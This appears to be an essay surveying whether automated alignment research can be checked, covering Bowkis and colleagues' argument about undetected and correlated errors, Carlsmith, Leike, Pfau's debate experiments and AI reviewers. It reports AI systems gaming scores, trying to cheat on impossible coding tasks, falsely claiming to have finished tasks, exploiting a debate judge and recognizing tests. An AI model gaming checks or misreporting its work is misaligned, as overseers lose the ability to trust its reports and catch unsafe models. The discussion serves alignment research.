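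The harm from having only 27 percent of approved methods be sound depends on how people use them. If engineers can try all 67 approved methods on a good benchmark, they will probably find some that work and lose only the time spent on the rest. But if a company judges a powerful model using five approved methods and needs all five to be sound, the chance that they all are is well under 1 percent. An independent second check would raise that chance to about one half.

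### The argument for undetected errors

The same problem is central to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that automated alignment research could convince a company that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if every agent involved is honestly trying to help. Deliberate sabotage by an AI system would make the research harder still to check, but their argument doesn't need it. It runs as follows:

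1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, a judgment drawn from all the evidence of how likely the next model is to be safe to use. The assessment must show a low risk, and the estimate must be accurate.
2. Researchers can measure the alignment of an advanced model only through proxies, and have to judge how much each result reveals about the model's behavior in use.
3. They then have to combine many results whose uncertainties are connected.
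4. Human judgment is systematically flawed at both of these tasks, so the assessment will contain errors that people don't notice. Agents that learn from human judgments will make such errors too.
5. The errors of AI agents are likely to be harder to find than those of human researchers.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a company could wrongly believe it has found a way to align its next model. If the company knew it had failed, it could stop.

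They give five reasons for the last step. One is optimization pressure. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, and the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss. In the screening example, suppose this training raised the share of unsound methods that pass the check from 5 percent to 30 percent. The check would then approve 294 unsound methods along with the 18 sound ones, so only 6 percent of the approved methods would be sound.

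AI agents also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model under test. A reviewer who noticed this could easily fix it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model might recognize a test from clues that people can't see.

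Automated alignment research is also hard to check because agents that share weights and training data are more likely than a group of people to make the same errors. When an assessment draws on thousands of AI-written results, it's harder to see how they depend on each other, and reviewers are under pressure to read quickly. Finally, a solution for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow, in which case they couldn't find an error however long they looked.

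These are reasons to expect the problem, but nobody has yet measured it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research, though common, are fairly easy to catch. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. Some of the five problems look easier to fix than others. Once a person has noticed a revealing file name, a simple program can search for others. A company could refuse to rely on arguments that its staff can't follow, though it might then have to do without the best available solution.

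Optimization pressure seems the most serious of the five, because better training by the same method makes the problem worse. The agents that gamed their scores in Anthropic's April experiment already did so in ways that none of the experimenters had predicted. The problem could grow further once agents design the measures of alignment as well as improve scores on them, because a flaw in a measure would carry over into all the research that used it.

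### How correct results can add up to a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every result in it is right. Their example is a set of ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, they could all be uninformative.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that people initially think the new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper reports a result twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the ten papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the risk is still 50 percent. The true risk is then

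0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

That is about 50 times as high, although no paper contains a mistake. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at about 5 percent. Only tests of the theory, or evidence that didn't depend on it, would lower the risk. The bottleneck in this example is independent evidence, and a thousand copies of one model could produce a great deal of research but little such evidence.

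Some dependencies between papers are easy to spot, such as when two studies use the same technique. Others may be unknown or may appear suddenly. If the next model acquires an ability that several papers had assumed it lacked, their conclusions all fail at once. A laboratory could try to simplify the problem by having an agent choose the few papers that matter most, but then it has to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed using networks of probabilities to show which pieces of evidence depend on each other, which would help with the dependencies people know about.

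### Whether later research would correct the errors

Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has made enormous progress despite such errors of judgment, because researchers build on each other's ideas and discover which ones fail. This works well in physics, where people can test most hypotheses, and less well in fields such as psychology.

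The decisive test of an alignment safety assessment is how the model behaves after its release. If the assessment was too optimistic, the company finds out by deploying a misaligned model, and that might be too late. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to perform hard-to-judge tasks reliably the first time.

That conclusion seems too strong for the models of 2026. They often state their intentions in their reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways, and companies have learned from failures that did limited damage, including break-ins that earlier audits had not predicted. Developers can keep correcting their methods as long as failures remain visible and survivable. But this approach helps least with the first model that can hide a failure or cause irreversible harm, and lessons from weaker models may not apply to it. Correction also takes time, so if the agents produce the next model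 within months, a company may assess that model using results that nobody has yet had a chance to refute.

### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate research by examining the output or the process that produced it. A reader who wants to know whether a textbook on string theory is accurate can work through the equations or find out who wrote it and how. In practice people do both. When they review a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they need to examine its output more carefully.

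For AI, evaluating the process means finding out how the system's behavior carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Researchers can run experiments on this and study the model's internal workings. They might also train an AI system to imitate one trusted researcher closely enough to rely on it wherever they would rely on that person, though nobody knows whether this would work.

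Evaluating how an agent does research could greatly ease the shortage of human attention. People would establish once that the agent is careful and honest, instead of checking each of its thousand papers. But a mistake in that judgment would affect all of them.

Carlsmith is also encouraged that biologists and physicists can judge each other's research well, which he credits mainly to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields with less of either, such as economics and neuroscience, find this harder. He expects companies to work hard to evaluate AIs' research on cancer or on AI capabilities, because they can't profit from it otherwise, and alignment researchers could borrow their methods. But he cautions that those methods might arrive too late if AI progress is very rapid, and that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment.

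He worries more about conceptual research, by which he means work that people can only judge by thinking and arguing about it, because they have a poor record of judging such work. Some alignment research is conceptual, including overall strategies and safety cases. Relativity doesn't count, since people could test its predictions.

Carlsmith's solution is to automate the testable research first. Huge numbers of automated researchers could run experiments on methods of checking, and people could then use the best methods on conceptual work. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he calls this a "one-two punch". It is a good reason to start with testable research, but Carlsmith admits that the experiments are harder to run on questions without agreed answers, like those in philosophy. The experiments might also show that even the best checking methods are of limited use.

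Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Both think that the final step is to combine varied evidence into one judgment of risk, and that people can't settle that judgment by experiment. Carlsmith is more confident that ordinary scientific practice will make the individual pieces of evidence reliable. He also has a nearer goal, a system about as good as the best human researchers, and thinks people can probably do the conceptual work needed to reach it.

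### Leike's view in 2026

Leike's confidence had grown by early 2026. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's models became considerably more aligned over the second half of 2025, according to automated audits by other AI systems. He calls the audits very imperfect but says other evidence supports their findings. He also thinks alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce.

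Leike says Anthropic devoted much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 to hard fuzzy tasks, the kind that worry Bowkis and colleagues, and made little progress. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has reliable labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help with them.

He doesn't think this has to stop automated alignment research. Researchers can already measure progress numerically in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision. In other areas, they could write a detailed scoring guide and keep revising it until agents can no longer game it easily. If agents lack research taste, people could train them on examples of it, or let them try many things and have them repeat the most interesting results several times. Repetition protects against lucky results, but it won't reveal that an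 experiment measures the wrong thing.

Leike adds that decisions based on taste take only a small part of his team's time. If they took 5 percent and AI did everything else instantly, the team would work 20 times as fast. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams were already willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff rather than lose their AI tools. If a team would get the same amount done either way, the tools make each person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive.

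His main answer is that people only need to build a system they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research. He says they will be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field. This is a reasonable reply to Wentworth's example, in which the client knows nothing about the subject. It is weaker against Bowkis and colleagues, who think experts' judgment is unreliable even within their own field.

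Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, raised the problem of correlated errors in a comment on Leike's post. He argued that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, not because each scientist has excellent judgment. If one model or a few similar ones do most of the research, the field loses this protection. People also can't isolate the fuzzy parts of the work and check only those, because an agent writing a long program decides dozens of times what to plot or which patterns to mention, so it can make an error of judgment anywhere.

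Leike agreed that correlated errors are worth worrying about. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, and to change the agents' instructions when they see the same error recurring. He also thinks most of the small judgment calls don't matter much. Both replies are plausible for errors that people eventually notice, but neither addresses an error that all the agents make and all the reviewers accept, which is the case Pfau has in mind. Nobody has a good estimate of how common such errors are.

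### Training agents for tasks that people judge badly

If people's approval is an unreliable guide, training agents directly on it won't make them reliable. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent will learn the tests' mistakes. To confirm that the skill has carried over, developers would also need either a better way to judge the harder task, which was the original problem, or a theory that predicts how training generalizes.

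The other alternative is scalable oversight. Most methods break a hard question into easier ones that people can answer, then combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for safety assessments. They argue that breaking up a question helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and some parts will still need difficult judgment. Existing methods also combine answers like steps in a proof, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on each other.

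Pfau describes 2026 experiments on debate in which a judge scores a solution after reading a critic's objections and, in some versions, a rebuttal. The researchers tried two ways of using extra criticism, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques and searching for the critique that lowered the score most. Averaging helped a lot, but searching helped very little, except in one set of coding problems where the judge also saw rebuttals.

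This is encouraging because averaging is simple and needs only more compute. But averaging removes only mistakes that vary at random from one critique to the next, not those that appear in all of them. Researchers hoped that a determined opponent in a debate would expose these shared mistakes, but in most of these settings the opponent added little. According to another research update that Pfau lists, training models on debate made their proposals more accurate, but the models also learned to exploit the judge.

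### AI as the checker

Checking is cognitive labor, so in principle AI can do it too. Agents can rerun experiments, read code line by line and search a paper for contradictions, and they can do so for every paper instead of a small sample. This helps a great deal if the bottleneck is people's time, because agents can reject the obvious failures and leave experts more time for the rest.

Adding more AI reviewers brings rapidly shrinking returns when their errors are alike. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, averaging the verdicts of n reviewers is only as good as averaging those of

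n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten reviewers are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 3.3. No number of them is worth more than 1/r. A laboratory would therefore gain more from a few reviewers that differ, such as models from other companies, experts from other fields or formal proofs, than from another thousand copies of the same model. The monitor at Anthropic that accepted Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation is a reminder of how easily one AI system can share another's mistake.

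AI checking becomes circular when the only reason to trust the checker is a judgment that itself needs checking. If a laboratory tests an AI reviewer for its safety assessments with planted flaws, somebody must decide whether those flaws resemble the ones that matter in real assessments. If the laboratory asks the same AI system, it learns nothing about the blind spots that system might have. DirectedEvolution's suggestion that AI could help verify plans for verifying alignment raised this problem. Wentworth replied that the client in the sketch would gain nothing by hiring somebody to work out how to check the expert's drawing, because she would then have to judge that person's plan, and that she would do better to try drawing the lines on paper herself.

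People can avoid this circularity by basing their trust in the checker on something they can establish without it. A computer can verify a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, and an experiment can refute a prediction. For less clear-cut work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents and reviewers on research projects that people finished too recently for the results to be in the model's training data. They also suggest measuring how much AI assistance improves non-experts' judgments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't without help. In a larger version of Leike's test, one team would have an agent hide errors throughout a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

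All of these tests use questions with known answers, so people still have to judge how far the results apply to questions nobody has answered. Better tests can make that judgment easier, and AI can help with the arguments for and against it. But when a company decides whether to trust its first automated researcher, it can't rely on that researcher's own work. Carlsmith likewise argues that if building a trustworthy automated researcher takes a lot of conceptual research, that research must come from people or from AI systems they already have other reasons to trust.
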